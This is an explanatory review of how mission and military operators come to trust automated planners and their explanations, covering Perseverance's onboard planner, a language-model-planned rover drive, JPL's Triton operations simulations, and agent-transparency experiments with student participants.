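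For about the first six months, the mission also had an onboard planner chair. The chair was an expert on how the planner scheduled activities, checked the new files, and produced the record of what the rover had done. Waldram credits having this expert in the room with helping the move from the old way of working to the new one. Other engineers later took over the chair's duties. An expert in the room can notice when a colleague has misunderstood something and can answer questions that a tool's designers didn't anticipate. None of the experiments with novices provided that kind of help.

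The scientists received simpler assurances. The planner could change the time of an activity, but the scientists still decided what the activity was and when it was allowed to happen. At first, when the designers combined several observations, they allowed only times that suited every observation, because they feared losing the scientists' trust if they broke this promise. The teams found this too restrictive and accepted a looser rule that should work 99% of the time.

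### Making the planner easier to predict

In its first months, the planner could start activities earlier or later when others ran shorter or longer, but it had to keep them in the same order. The planning tools enforced this by automatically adding constraints to every plan. Connell and colleagues say the extra development work was worthwhile because it helped build trust and gave engineers time to finish testing.

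These limits also wasted some of the planner's abilities, and lifting them became the team's highest strategic priority after urgent repairs. The planner can now reorder activities within the limits that staff set, and add optional ones if there is enough time and energy. Other features remain switched off, such as the field for each activity's preferred start time, which the mission has no plans to use. Waldram says the benefit of such features did not justify the effort of testing and introducing them. Connell and colleagues add that more features don't always make software better, because operators have to keep them all in mind.

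Staff also avoid plans that could turn out in completely different ways, so that they don't discover in the morning that the rover drilled a rock when they expected a drive. The team first considered simulating many possible days and preventing the bad ones. It now simulates the most likely day and deals with problems as they arise. This greatly reduces the number of "unless" clauses that an explanation would need. An experiment that compares explanations of a fixed set of plans cannot test the approach of choosing plans that need less explaining.

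### Why the schedules surprised experienced staff

The onboard planner doesn't backtrack (return to earlier placements to improve them), because the rover's computer is too slow. Reich and Chien (2025) estimate in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that a modern mobile phone has 50 times the computing power, and the planner has to share the rover's computer with other critical software. Even without backtracking, the team had to allow up to a minute for each new schedule. Parjan and Gaines explain in *In OBP We Trust* that the planner doesn't look ahead either, so when it places an activity, it ignores the ones still to come.

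Suppose staff ask for photographs at any time between 9:00 and 14:00 and a drive at noon. If the photographs have the higher priority, the planner schedules them first, at 9:00, and then adds the drive. A person would notice that taking the photographs just before the drive could save the rover from waking up twice, and that the camera would need less heating in the warmer air. The planner keeps the photographs at 9:00 because that time breaks no rule.

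Hazelrig and colleagues warn that people who expect the rover to make the smart choice may be surprised by how "dumb" the system is. They recommend training staff to accept that nine times out of ten (a rule of thumb, not a measured rate), an activity will start as early as they have allowed, even if this wastes energy. They also recommend giving staff on Earth an automatic way to adjust the permitted times, so that starting early is efficient too.

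Only someone with some expertise would be surprised by this, because a novice wouldn't know the drawbacks of waking the rover early. The explanations that Chakraborti and colleagues call complete would not help. They show that the plan is the best possible once the person's model is correct, but here someone who knew everything in the planner's model would still see a better schedule. Operators need to know how the planner searches, and one sentence about early starts covers most cases.

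The scheduler on Earth runs on faster computers, so it could have backtracked and produced better schedules. The team instead gave it the same method as the onboard planner, so that staff would get used to the method before the rover depended on it.

### Incidents and trust

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had carried out more than 400 plans covering over 700 Martian days, with more than 12,000 activities that staff had requested. It revised its schedule 16 times a day on average. By early 2025, it had run as many as 55 rounds of scheduling in a day and as few as five.

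Staff also use the planner for the riskiest work. The rover took its first rock sample under the planner's control a week after the changeover, although some people had predicted that nobody would ever use the planner for sampling. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) covers the mission up to September 2024. It reports that the planner had been active for every driving, arm and sampling activity since the 934th Martian day, around the time it took over.

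With so many revisions, the plan that staff approve no longer reliably shows what the rover did. The mission therefore has one tool that copies the approved plan and replaces its times with the latest ones from the rover, and another that shows how the schedule changed during the day. Operators rely on these tools to reconstruct what happened, which Castano and colleagues consider necessary when a spacecraft replans on board. They also use them to set the starting conditions for the next plan.

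Between October 2023 and March 2025, staff filed 25 incident reports connected with the new system, out of 159 for the whole mission. Waldram counted generously, including anything to do with the new way of working. Staff caught far more of the problems on Earth than on the rover. Six reports involved failed activities, and when causes overlapped, Waldram split a report between them:

| Cause of the failed activities | Reports |
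|---|---|
| Heating information prepared for the planner | 3.5 |
| The planner's own software | 1.5 |
| A process in the ground tools | 1 |

Most of these failures therefore began with the information that people and tools had given the planner. An explanation that relied on the heating information being correct would not have exposed the error.

Heating caused confusion even when nothing failed. The designers had to work around limits in the rover's hardware and older software, and users can't see these workarounds. Hazelrig and colleagues admit that the rover sometimes appears to disobey the laws of physics as a result. They also say that unfamiliar kinds of failure can make experienced operators less confident, because they are used to simple command errors they can recognise and fix quickly. In their view, a system like this needs a lot of goodwill and many successes to survive its failures.

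Before the changeover, the team discussed what would make it return to the old system. It would accept a ten-hour planning shift on the first day, but would reconsider if plans for a single day kept taking eight hours or more. It expected almost any strange behaviour in the heating to be enough for a return. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that in nearly two years the team returned to the old system only when the Sun came between Earth and Mars. Hazelrig and colleagues also mention planned returns for software updates and for emergencies in which the rover shuts down most of its functions. Planning a single day now takes less than six hours on average.

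Connell and colleagues say that getting people to agree on the new process and trust the system was often harder than developing it. Waldram's account suggests that people changed their minds because staff got used to writing constraints, developers checked that the tools represented those constraints correctly, and the mission began to save time and energy. One scientist was delighted when a film of dust devils ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that 96% of optional activities had succeeded. Operators had marked them as optional because their own cautious forecasts often showed too little energy, so the results gave them good reason to trust the planner more than the forecasts.

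### Was it the explanations?

The mission never compared a team that had Crosscheck with a team that didn't. Staff received the explanations along with months of practice, a realistic simulator, an expert in the room and a planner with restricted abilities. Any of these could have made the changeover work. The reports have no data on how much each one contributed, how often operators open Crosscheck, or whether it leads them to better decisions.

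The closest thing to a separate result is from Ramaswamy, Agrawal and colleagues (2019), in *Supporting Automation in Spacecraft Activity Planning with Simulation and Visualization*. They designed a display of the many ways a schedule might turn out, and their preliminary results suggested that it made operators more confident in the scheduler and more likely to adopt it. That is useful to a team trying to introduce a planner, but a display could raise confidence without helping anyone notice a bad schedule.

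Continued use is also an imperfect measure of trust. Perseverance's power source is weakening, and the planner saves energy, so the mission had a strong reason to keep it whether or not every operator felt comfortable with it. Chien concludes that the small number of anomalies justifies the operators' trust. That record shows that the system is reliable, but it is weaker evidence that operators would recognise an unsuitable plan, because they have had few chances to miss one.

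Except for studies by researchers who observed rover staff, the evidence comes from people who built the planners and want them to succeed. They are often candid, as when they call their planner dumb or admit that they still have three conflicting models of the rover's power. But they had no reason to look for operators who accept whatever the planner suggests, and such operators would be hard to notice from inside a project that was working well.

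The operators are changing too. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 members left the team responsible for driving, the arm and sampling between September 2024 and December 2025, and that the mission replaced only 40% of the staff it lost. Newcomers can watch recordings of the 2023 training, but they missed the rehearsals and the months with an expert in the room. They may need more explanation than the people who went through the changeover, though they have no habits from the old system to unlearn.

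### Two drives planned with a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes that staff had planned with Claude, a language model from Anthropic that can also interpret images. In *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, describes how it carried out the test. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a path with waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions. Human drivers had chosen the waypoints on Mars missions for 28 years.

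Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. NASA says the path of the second drive was very close to the planned one.

JPL describes the route as the model's work, without input from human route planners. But according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers gave the model data and experience from years of driving, reviewed its plans and made minor changes. Anthropic also reports the engineers' estimate that this method will halve route-planning time. The company has an interest in that figure, and two drives are little evidence for it.

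The accounts also disagree about which images the model had. JPL says it used the same images and data as human planners, but Anthropic says it did not have the ground images, which gave the drivers a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor. The drivers divided that part of the route more finely than the model had. Neither account mentions the model explaining its choices to them. With an explanation based only on the orbital images, the drivers would still have needed the ground images to see the ripples clearly.

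## What have simulations and observation of space mission staff shown?

Castano and colleagues at JPL simulated how a team might run a mission in which an imaginary spacecraft repeatedly flies past Neptune's largest moon, Triton. A Mars rover in trouble usually stops and waits while staff on Earth work out what to do, but a spacecraft flying past Triton can't stop, and a radio signal from Earth takes about four hours to reach it. Its onboard software would have to change the plan by itself, and staff would learn about the change afterwards.

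This mission's staff would send the spacecraft a ranked list of goals instead of a timetable. They would need to know in advance what the software might do with those goals, and afterward what it did and why.

### Three days with one plume

Six people took part, and each played a role on the mission team. Four worked on real JPL missions, as a scientist, an instrument engineer, a mission planner and a data management engineer. The other two belonged to the research team and already knew the scenario. One played a second scientist and the other an "autonomy engineer", the specialist in the onboard planner. Castano and colleagues don't say how many years of experience any of the six had.

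The simulation had three stages over three days. In the first, participants received data showing an unexpected plume, an eruption from Triton's surface. Observing it again would interfere with the existing plan, and the plume might die down before the next pass. The researchers guided the group towards a conditional goal, to photograph the plume only if the onboard software found it was still active. In the second stage, participants studied detailed forecasts and sent their goals to the spacecraft.

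In the third stage, they worked out what had happened from the data the spacecraft sent back. It had found and photographed the plume. But the researchers had also made the camera reset during the pass, so the spacecraft captured only the less important of the features in the original plan.

The tools were mock-ups operated by a facilitator. Because participants had to ask for each screen, they often explained what they wanted to see and why, which was useful to the designers. But the study can't show whether staff could find the same information alone, or how quickly. The researchers recorded the discussions, collected written comments and sorted both by theme. They had no comparison group and did not score anyone's decisions.

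### More detail, earlier

Participants first saw a rough forecast. They assumed that the spacecraft could not make all three observations they wanted, and had a lively discussion about which to favour. They then saw a detailed forecast, based on 10,000 simulated outcomes, which gave a 2% chance of getting all three. One scientist remarked that a real team might have spent a month arguing over a choice it didn't have to make, with "a lot of arguments and drama for nothing".

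The rough forecast was meant to follow the most likely course of events, so it couldn't show an outcome with a 2% chance. Such a forecast makes a conflict that depends on luck look absolute. The goal conflicts that Eifler and colleagues explain are absolute, because no plan can achieve all the goals together. But an explanation that the Triton mission's three observations were incompatible would have been slightly wrong.

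Even a 2% chance can be worth discussing, because staff can sometimes pursue it without giving up much. They can put the third observation at the bottom of the list, and the spacecraft will attempt it only if there is room. Castano and colleagues concluded that staff should see more of the simulations early on, partly so they could look for ways to make the good outcomes more likely.

Percentages also caused disagreement. When the group added a new observation, the chance of completing one scientist's existing observation fell from almost 100% to 70%. That scientist felt the change had compromised the observation, even though it would probably still happen. The group discussed several compromises, including ways to relax the plan without relying on the onboard software. The scientist would have objected more strongly if the original targets had been very important and the spacecraft had no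 other chance to photograph them. An explanation that gave only the new percentage would have left out both considerations.

Some scientists also pointed out that the forecasts relied on models of poorly understood places, and called this somewhat arbitrary. The 70% might depend, for example, on a guess about how long plumes last. A scientist who disagreed with that guess would have good reason to reject the forecast, however clearly the tool presented it.

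Participants usually started with a summary that grouped similar outcomes. They looked for groups in which the spacecraft nearly ran out of a resource or a goal happened at a different time, then opened individual plans for details. One scientist said that switching between the summary and individual plans hinted at whether time or power was the problem, which could help people decide what to change. The staff built an explanation themselves by comparing cases, whereas most experiments with novices supply a finished one. This was manageable with one plume, but Castano and colleagues expect more complicated plans to produce 20 or more groups of outcomes, and say that the grouping needs more work.

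The tools could show a plan as a timeline or as a network diagram of how its tasks depended on each other. Participants mostly used the timeline. The autonomy engineer, who gave the most detailed account, did almost all of the analysis with the timeline, short warnings and a chart of resources. This engineer belonged to the research team and knew the scenario beforehand, and so may have needed the diagram less than a newcomer would. Castano and colleagues suspect that staff could do without the diagram only because the plan was simple.

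Similar doubts apply to the scientists' comments. Only two people played scientists, one of them was on the research team, and the quotations don't show which one was speaking.

### Working out what happened

Staff on existing missions compare what a spacecraft did with what they had predicted. This is fairly simple when there is one prediction, but with an onboard planner there may be thousands, most describing events that never happened. Participants looked for the group of predictions most like the real events and then checked for differences. One engineer noted that the best match could also suggest what the planner had chosen if the data about its decisions had not arrived yet.

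Castano and colleagues added the camera reset to see how far operators would trust the software after it did something unexpected. Their findings don't include whether trust changed, whether participants identified the reset as the cause of the missing photograph, or how long they took. These results would have been useful because few studies have asked professionals to explain a failure whose cause the researchers knew.

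Mission staff may also need to know why the spacecraft did not report something. If it reports no plumes, there may have been none, or someone may have set the detection software's threshold too high. Sending every photograph to Earth would settle the question but take too much radio capacity. Castano and colleagues propose a program that estimates how likely each explanation is.

To see how this could work, suppose that a plume is in view on half of all passes and that working software detects 90% of them. Also suppose there is a 2% chance that the threshold is so high that the software never detects anything. Working software would report nothing on 55% of passes (the half without a plume, plus a tenth of the rest). After five passes without a report, the probability of a bad threshold is

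$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.55^{5}} \approx 0.29,$$

if the passes are independent. Five silent passes would therefore raise the probability of a fault from 2% to 29%. But if plumes are in view on only one pass in ten, the same calculation gives 3%. Staff who see only the final percentage can't tell how much of it comes from the data and how much from an assumption about Triton.

The 2022 study did not test automated explanations of plans. The mock-ups included warnings and likely reasons why a goal did not fit, but Castano and colleagues left tools for explaining and improving plans to later work. *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues, 2022), from the same project, also lists explanations of the onboard planner's decisions as future work. The simulation is therefore better evidence of the information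 that professionals look for than of whether a plan explanation helps them.

### A harder simulation

The project later ran a second simulation over several days and more than one pass. Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) report it briefly in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*, and JPL's *Operations for Autonomy* (2022) describes what is probably the same simulation. In addition to plumes, the planning side included storms and measurements of gravity and magnetic fields, according to JPL's *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (2022).

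| | First simulation | Second simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Six, two of them from the research team | Eight JPL scientists and operators; any links to the research team not reported |
| Task | Fit a new plume into the plan for one pass | Plan and analyse two passes with competing goals |
| Planner's decisions | One simple conditional goal | Some that were hard to understand at first sight |
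| Faults | One camera reset | Several |
| Reported result | Themes from discussions and written comments | Tools supported the work and helped users gain trust |

The second simulation was a better test because there was more to explain and more that could go wrong. Castano and colleagues conclude that operators could command the spacecraft effectively and interpret the software's decisions with confidence. None of these three reports includes counts of correct interpretations or of the faults participants found.

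Confidence is a poor substitute for those figures, because an onboard planner can hide a fault by working around it. If a battery weakened, the planner might move a few tasks and still achieve every important goal, and an operator who looked only at the goals would be confident that nothing was wrong. Castano and colleagues warn that staff will have to inspect the spacecraft's condition closely to notice such problems.

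The 2023 report also recommends an autonomy engineer for future missions, a role that somebody had played in the first simulation, because early user studies suggested that it made the work much easier. The autonomy engineer understands both the planner and traditional operations, and can explain one in terms of the other. An expert in the room gave Perseverance's staff similar help during their first months with the onboard planner. On a team like this, the main reader of an automated explanation may be a specialist who then explains the decision to everyone else. A test in which people read explanations by themselves would miss this second step, when a colleague can ask questions or the specialist can pass on a mistake.

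The project also designed a tool to explain why the planner scheduled a task at a particular time. JPL's *Operations for Autonomy* (2023) describes a display of the task's priority, the order in which the planner placed the tasks, and the times that each kind of constraint allowed. The display also highlights which tasks affect a resource. Perseverance's staff get much the same information from Crosscheck.

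The project found that people in different roles mean different things when they ask "why". If the camera took its photographs late, a power engineer might want to know what had drained the battery, while a scientist might want to know why another observation came first. A correct answer to one question could be useless to the person asking the other. JPL recommends giving people enough context to form their own understanding of the planner's decisions.

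Staff can no longer check that the spacecraft followed the one predicted sequence, so they count its behaviour as normal if it was "in family", meaning similar to something in the simulations. Bhamidipati, Rossi and Castano (2024), in *Downlink Analysis of Onboard Decisions and Execution Anomalies*, presented software that scores this similarity between 0 and 1 and allows for events that start early or run at a different speed. They tested it on simulated flights, with one standing in for the real flight, but not with staff.

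The method depends on the simulations covering what could happen. If they leave out a rare but harmless event, the software may raise a false alarm, and if a fault nobody thought of produces familiar-looking data, the software may miss it. Even an accurate record of the tasks can mislead. In one example, vibrations blur three photographs so badly that they are useless to the scientists, but the software records the task as a success because the camera carried out every command.

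### Goals that form in conversation

JPL's *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (2023) advises future missions to train staff on autonomy early and not to underestimate the work of modelling what people want. Vaquero and colleagues explain that this modelling is hard partly because people may be unable to state their goals formally or see all the trade-offs. Missions rarely write down how goals relate to each other, and staff work this out in discussion.

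Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, studied those discussions through interviews of 45 to 90 minutes with ten people who ran Mars rovers. All ten had worked on Curiosity, and six had also worked on Perseverance. Seven were veterans of Mars missions and three were early in their operations careers.

Chan and colleagues found that staff form their intentions gradually, as science and engineering teams exchange requests and objections. Scientists discuss which observations matter most, and engineers run simulations to tell them what is feasible. The finished plan combines the decisions of many people, some of whom may have changed their minds along the way.

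Several interviewees spent much of their time making this exchange work. One thought hard about how to put scientific requests in terms engineers would understand. Another used to run between rooms and, during remote work, listened to four video meetings at once. A third tried to anticipate arguments and propose compromises early. The missions created some of these coordinating roles only months after operations began, when the need became obvious.

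About 40% of the quotations that Chan and colleagues analysed concerned building understanding between science and engineering. This figure partly reflects the choice of interviewees, since seven of the ten had coordinating roles. Interviews also depend on what people remember and choose to mention. But the Neptune simulation provides some support for the finding, because the researchers watched the scientist whose chances fell to 70% negotiate with colleagues.

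Experiments with one participant at a time leave all of this out. In the family-afternoon experiments, the researchers set the goals and the points each was worth, so an explanation could treat both as settled. A rover scientist who learns that an observation was dropped for a higher-priority one may reasonably ask who set the priorities. The planner's model contains the ranking, but perhaps only the people who were at the meeting remember the reasons for it.

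People also adapt explanations in ways that current planners don't. One interviewee described giving only the facts to a colleague who liked to make her own decisions, and a recommendation to another who was happy to have one. Model reconciliation would give both colleagues the same explanation if they had the same gaps in their knowledge.

Chan and colleagues mention that new operators train for months and shadow experienced staff before they can take part. By then, they have probably heard the reasons for many decisions that a program would have to explain to a novice in an experiment.

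### When mission staff aren't available

JPL's researchers could recruit mission staff because both groups work at the same laboratory. The developers of MEXAR, a planning tool for the European spacecraft Mars Express, could not get the tool's real users for a usability test, so they tested it on four people with planning experience instead.

Stand-ins like these can reveal a good deal about a tool. If someone who understands planning can't find a button or misreads a chart, mission staff may well have the same trouble. A realistic task also makes researchers deal with complications that toy domains leave out. If an explanation becomes too long to read under those conditions, the problem is probably the explanation rather than the reader.

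It is harder to learn from stand-ins whether staff would make good decisions. Someone who has never run the mission can't tell that the model omits an instrument's recurring faults, or that the scientists would never give up a certain observation. Stand-ins may accept a plan with such a flaw because they lack the knowledge to object, or reject a sound plan because they don't know a routine that everyone on the mission takes for granted.

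Colleagues recruited as participants may judge a tool more kindly because its designers work in the same laboratory, especially when asked a general question about whether they trust it. Politeness is less likely to affect the results when participants have to diagnose a faulty camera, because the researchers know what went wrong and can check whether each person found it.

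## What do studies of military operators show, and who took part in them?

Military research laboratories have studied a problem much like the one at JPL, with far more participants. A person supervises several robot vehicles, a program recommends where to send them, and the researchers vary how much of its reasoning the program shows. Each recommendation usually concerns one decision rather than a whole day's plan. But the researchers know which recommendations are wrong, so they can count how many people accept them. The reports on the space simulations don't give this figure.

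Few such experiments exist. For *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir searched all safety-critical fields, civil and military, for controlled experiments on this question and found 17.

### Military tasks and student participants

Studies of military tasks don't always use military participants. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, a 2017 report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Wright, Chen and colleagues begin with the many things a soldier on a battlefield has to do at once, then describe two experiments in which 120 people guided a convoy past roadside bombs and other hazards. The participants were students and local residents recruited through the University of Central Florida, with an average age of about 21. Wright and colleagues call them operators throughout, but they were novices as the term is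 used here.

Two Australian experiments had people choose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission. The participants were 131 undergraduates in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) and 73 in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025). The screen showed a statement describing each mission, but this was only to make the task look realistic and had no bearing on which vehicle was the right choice. The results might well hold for officers who did the same task, but they would have little opportunity to use their military knowledge.

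Military staff sometimes help design a study instead of taking part in it. For *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), which used a similar task, the researchers consulted Australian Defence about what information the display should include. Such advice makes the display more realistic, but it doesn't show how an officer would use it.

### The transparency model

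Many of these experiments use a model from Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. An agent here is a program that observes its surroundings and acts, or recommends actions, to reach a goal. Situation awareness is a psychological term for noticing what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Chen and colleagues adapted these three parts to describe what a person needs to know about an agent:

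| Level | What the person learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing: its current state, its goal and the action it proposes | "Send the drone to the harbour" |
| 2 | Why: its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "It is the fastest vehicle within range" |
| 3 | What it expects: the likely result, the chance of success and how uncertain these are | "It should arrive in ten minutes, but fog may delay it" |

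Level 2 is the closest to a plan explanation. Level 3 is more like the forecasts in the Triton simulation.

In the original theory of situation awareness, each level builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues don't think this has to be true of information about an agent. Someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result, without the reasons.

They also don't expect more information to make people trust an agent more. The goal is for people to accept the right recommendations and reject the wrong ones, so if the agent is unreliable, a good display should reveal that, and trust should fall.

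*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies and found that researchers had added different information at the higher levels of transparency. One team added the agent's uncertainty, another its predictions, and Wright's team the age of the agent's information. If people do worse at the highest level, the cause may be the particular item added rather than the amount of information.

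### Choosing between two plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had people "play the role" of an operator in charge of several kinds of unmanned vehicle. The wording suggests that this wasn't their job. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as an alternative. Participants did a block of eight missions at each of three levels of transparency: plans alone, plans with reasons, and plans with reasons and uncertainty.

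In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of something outside its calculations, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants received this information in messages, along with irrelevant ones. They could therefore have information the planner lacked, as operators often do. Participants in the map and delivery experiments described earlier had no such extra information.

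The reasons included each vehicle's speed, how much ground it could cover and whether it suited the surroundings. Participants read them in a text box and saw them in a wheel-shaped diagram, where the size of each wedge showed how much a factor mattered. When the agent's assessment of a factor was uncertain, that factor's wedge became transparent and a line of text explained why, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed.

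Participants did better with more information, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. Bhaskara reports that when the agent was right, participants accepted 87% of its recommendations if they saw its reasons, an increase of 11% over the plans alone. When they also saw uncertainty information, they accepted 89%, which was not significantly different.

Stowers and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2016, again with people in the role of an operator. They added the agent's predictions before adding its uncertainty. Bhaskara reports that participants accepted correct recommendations most often when they had all the information, and least often when they had the agent's reasons but not its predictions. But Stowers and colleagues published no statistics for this result, so it could be due to chance.

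Their agent also reported its assumptions. In one case, the time needed to search for a man was uncertain, and the agent assumed that someone would find him quickly. Reporting this assumption is useful because anyone with reason to think the man was hiding could disagree with it and discount the whole forecast. An estimate of the search time alone would not have allowed this.

Showing uncertainty had mixed effects. Stowers's participants found the display less usable once it included uncertainty, while Mercado and colleagues' participants found theirs more usable. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, trust rose only when the agent revealed its uncertainty. In another study that Bhaskara reviews, about a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers, trust rose when the robot gave its reasons, and showing its uncertainty as well didn't raise trust further. The undergraduates in *Transparency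 improves the accuracy of automation use* made 200 decisions each. They used the recommendations more accurately when the display was more transparent, but information about how confident the program was didn't help them.

Most of these experiments give people a recommendation and its reasons together, so it is unclear which of the two helps. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated them in another unmanned-vehicle task, reported in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. The extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, even though people seemed to study it more closely without one. The researchers had expected it to help most when people had no recommendation and had to work out the answer themselves. Perhaps it is easier to check a proposed answer against a set of facts than to work one out from them. If so, a planner that showed operators its data but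 not its plan would be of little help.

Gegoff and colleagues also found that people given the most information decided faster and reported a lower workload than people given a moderate amount. Chen and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people would have more to read, although they noted that a program can save people work by doing some of the calculations for them.

### Routing a convoy

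Wright and colleagues gave their participants much more to do. A convoy made up of the participant's own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle followed a planned route through a simulated city. Icons on the map marked possible hazards, such as dense fog or a bomb, and at each one an agent called RoboLeader suggested another route. Participants also learned from a commander's messages whether the hazard was real or had cleared. Meanwhile, they had to watch the camera feeds for enemies, ignore messages meant for other units and answer questions about their surroundings.

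Each person made 18 decisions in three missions of about half an hour each, and RoboLeader was wrong in six of those decisions. Participants first trained for about an hour and a half and had to pass a test, so the session took about three and a half hours, several times as long as the planning experiments with crowdworkers. Five people fell asleep, and the researchers sent them home.

The first experiment had three groups of 20. One group saw only the suggestion to change route. The second also saw the reason, such as a possible bomb. The third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report.

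Participants accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong suggestions without reasons and 1.14 with reasons. When they were given both the reasons and the age of the report, they accepted 2.65, an increase that cancelled most of the benefit of giving reasons. Because the groups were small, the size of that increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 2.7 additional wrong suggestions.

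Wright and colleagues think the age of the report made the situation ambiguous, and that participants responded by deferring to the agent. They call this complacency. But the researchers had also told participants that the suggested route was at least as safe as the original one. If a report of a bomb is four hours old and the bomb may no longer be there, taking a detour that is at least as safe is sensible, and a cautious officer might do the same. The scoring counted the detour as an error whenever the commander had reported that the road was clear.

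The group with reasons alone made the best decisions but found RoboLeader less usable than either other group did. It also had the lowest average trust, although only the difference from the third group was significant. Wright and colleagues had predicted that reasons would increase trust, but the result is closer to what Chen and colleagues would expect from people who have noticed that an agent is wrong a third of the time. A team that chose the display users trusted most would have picked one of the two that led to worse decisions.

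### When participants knew more about the routes

The second experiment used the same convoy and 60 new participants from the same pool. This time the map showed hazards on both the original route and the suggested one. RoboLeader's reasons were also longer, because they covered every hazard and how much weight the agent gave it.

Participants accepted few wrong suggestions, averaging 1.00 without reasons, 0.90 with reasons, and 1.50 with both reasons and the age of the report. These differences could easily be due to chance. Taken alone, the figures suggest that people who know enough about their surroundings can catch an agent's mistakes without explanations, but the right suggestions participants rejected point to a different conclusion.

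| Information from the agent | Wrong suggestions rejected | Right suggestions rejected | Correct decisions out of 18 | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazards shown on original route only** | | | | |
| Suggestion | 46% | 7% | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| Suggestion and reason | 81% | 9% | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of report | 56% | 6% | 14.7 | 1.7 |
| **Hazards shown on both routes** | | | | |
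| Suggestion | 83% | 31% | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Suggestion and reason | 85% | 32% | 13.3 | 1.5 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of report | 75% | 26% | 13.4 | 1.3 |

The last column measures how well people told wrong suggestions from right ones, regardless of how willing they were to reject suggestions in general. If $H$ is the share of wrong suggestions they rejected and $F$ the share of right ones, then

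$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A person who rejected both kinds equally often would score 0. The values in the table come from group averages, so they are approximate.

Among participants who saw no reasons, those with the fuller map rejected far more wrong suggestions than those with the simpler map (83% against 46%), but they also rejected over four times as many right ones. The two groups' $d'$ was almost the same, so the fuller map seems to have made people more willing to reject suggestions but not much better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Participants with the fuller map averaged little more than 13 correct decisions, when accepting every suggestion would have given them 12.

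Reasons made a large difference with the simpler map and almost none with the fuller one. This may be because explanations matter less to people who know more, but the two experiments also differed in other ways, as Wright and colleagues acknowledge. With the fuller map, participants saw one piece of information about the original route and two about the alternative, which gave them more grounds for rejecting it. The reasons were also longer and included the weights. Any of these changes could have reduced the benefit.

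Differences between people also mattered more in the second experiment. Participants with poorer scores on a memory test accepted more wrong suggestions, and those whose questionnaire answers suggested they relied heavily on automation made fewer correct decisions. Both relationships were modest, with the memory test accounting for about 8% of the variation. Armed forces select people for demanding jobs, so operators may differ from students in such abilities even before training.

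A military would also not keep an agent in service if it were wrong a third of the time. Suppose an agent made 1,000 suggestions and only ten were wrong. If people rejected suggestions at the same rates as the group given reasons in the second experiment, they would catch eight or nine of the wrong ones but also reject more than 300 good ones. As they saw how reliable the agent was, they would probably become less suspicious and reject fewer good suggestions, but they would also catch fewer mistakes. The experiments can't show how far either number would fall.

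### What can be compared with serving personnel?

Serving personnel have taken part in other work. Military pilots have used a planning agent in a helicopter simulator at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces. Military users have also tried IMPACT, a planner for several kinds of unmanned vehicle and one of the designs Chen and colleagues use to illustrate their model.

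The pilots can't be compared directly with the students, because they flew a simulated helicopter and had a different mission, agent and equipment. To isolate the effect of training, a study would need soldiers to guide the same convoy as the students, or students to fly the same helicopter missions as the pilots.

Accuracy is the hardest result to compare. In the convoy experiments, a message from the commander determined whether each suggestion was right. Real plans often have no agreed score, so the percentage of correct decisions would depend on who judged them.

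The students' decision times would mean little in a moving convoy, because the simulation paused while they decided. In the first experiment they took about eight seconds, with or without reasons. In the second, reasons added less than two seconds to an average of 11, and the increase was not quite statistically significant. The pause began when a participant acknowledged a suggestion and lasted until they made a choice, so they could read the reasons without missing an enemy on the cameras or driving closer to a bomb. Soldiers would have to read while the vehicles kept moving, so the explanation might take up much more than two seconds of their attention.

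The same pause makes the workload results hard to interpret. Neither convoy experiment found a significant effect of reasons on overall workload, as measured by a standard questionnaire. In the second, participants who saw reasons had slightly smaller pupils, which usually indicates less mental effort. But reading an explanation is unlikely to feel like a burden when everything else stops. The questionnaire scores are also personal impressions, so a student and a pilot who give the same score haven't necessarily worked equally hard.

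The convoy experiments provide little data on how participants used explanations that could be compared with other groups. Wright and colleagues tracked participants' eyes, but used the recordings to estimate workload rather than to find out who had read RoboLeader's reasons. Those recordings might have helped to explain why showing the age of a report did so much harm. If participants barely glanced at the age, ambiguity is an unlikely cause. They may instead have kept going back to it, trying to work out how far to trust a four-hour-old report. Military training could help with that, because a soldier who knows how quickly such reports go out of date might make better decisions with the same message that confused the students.

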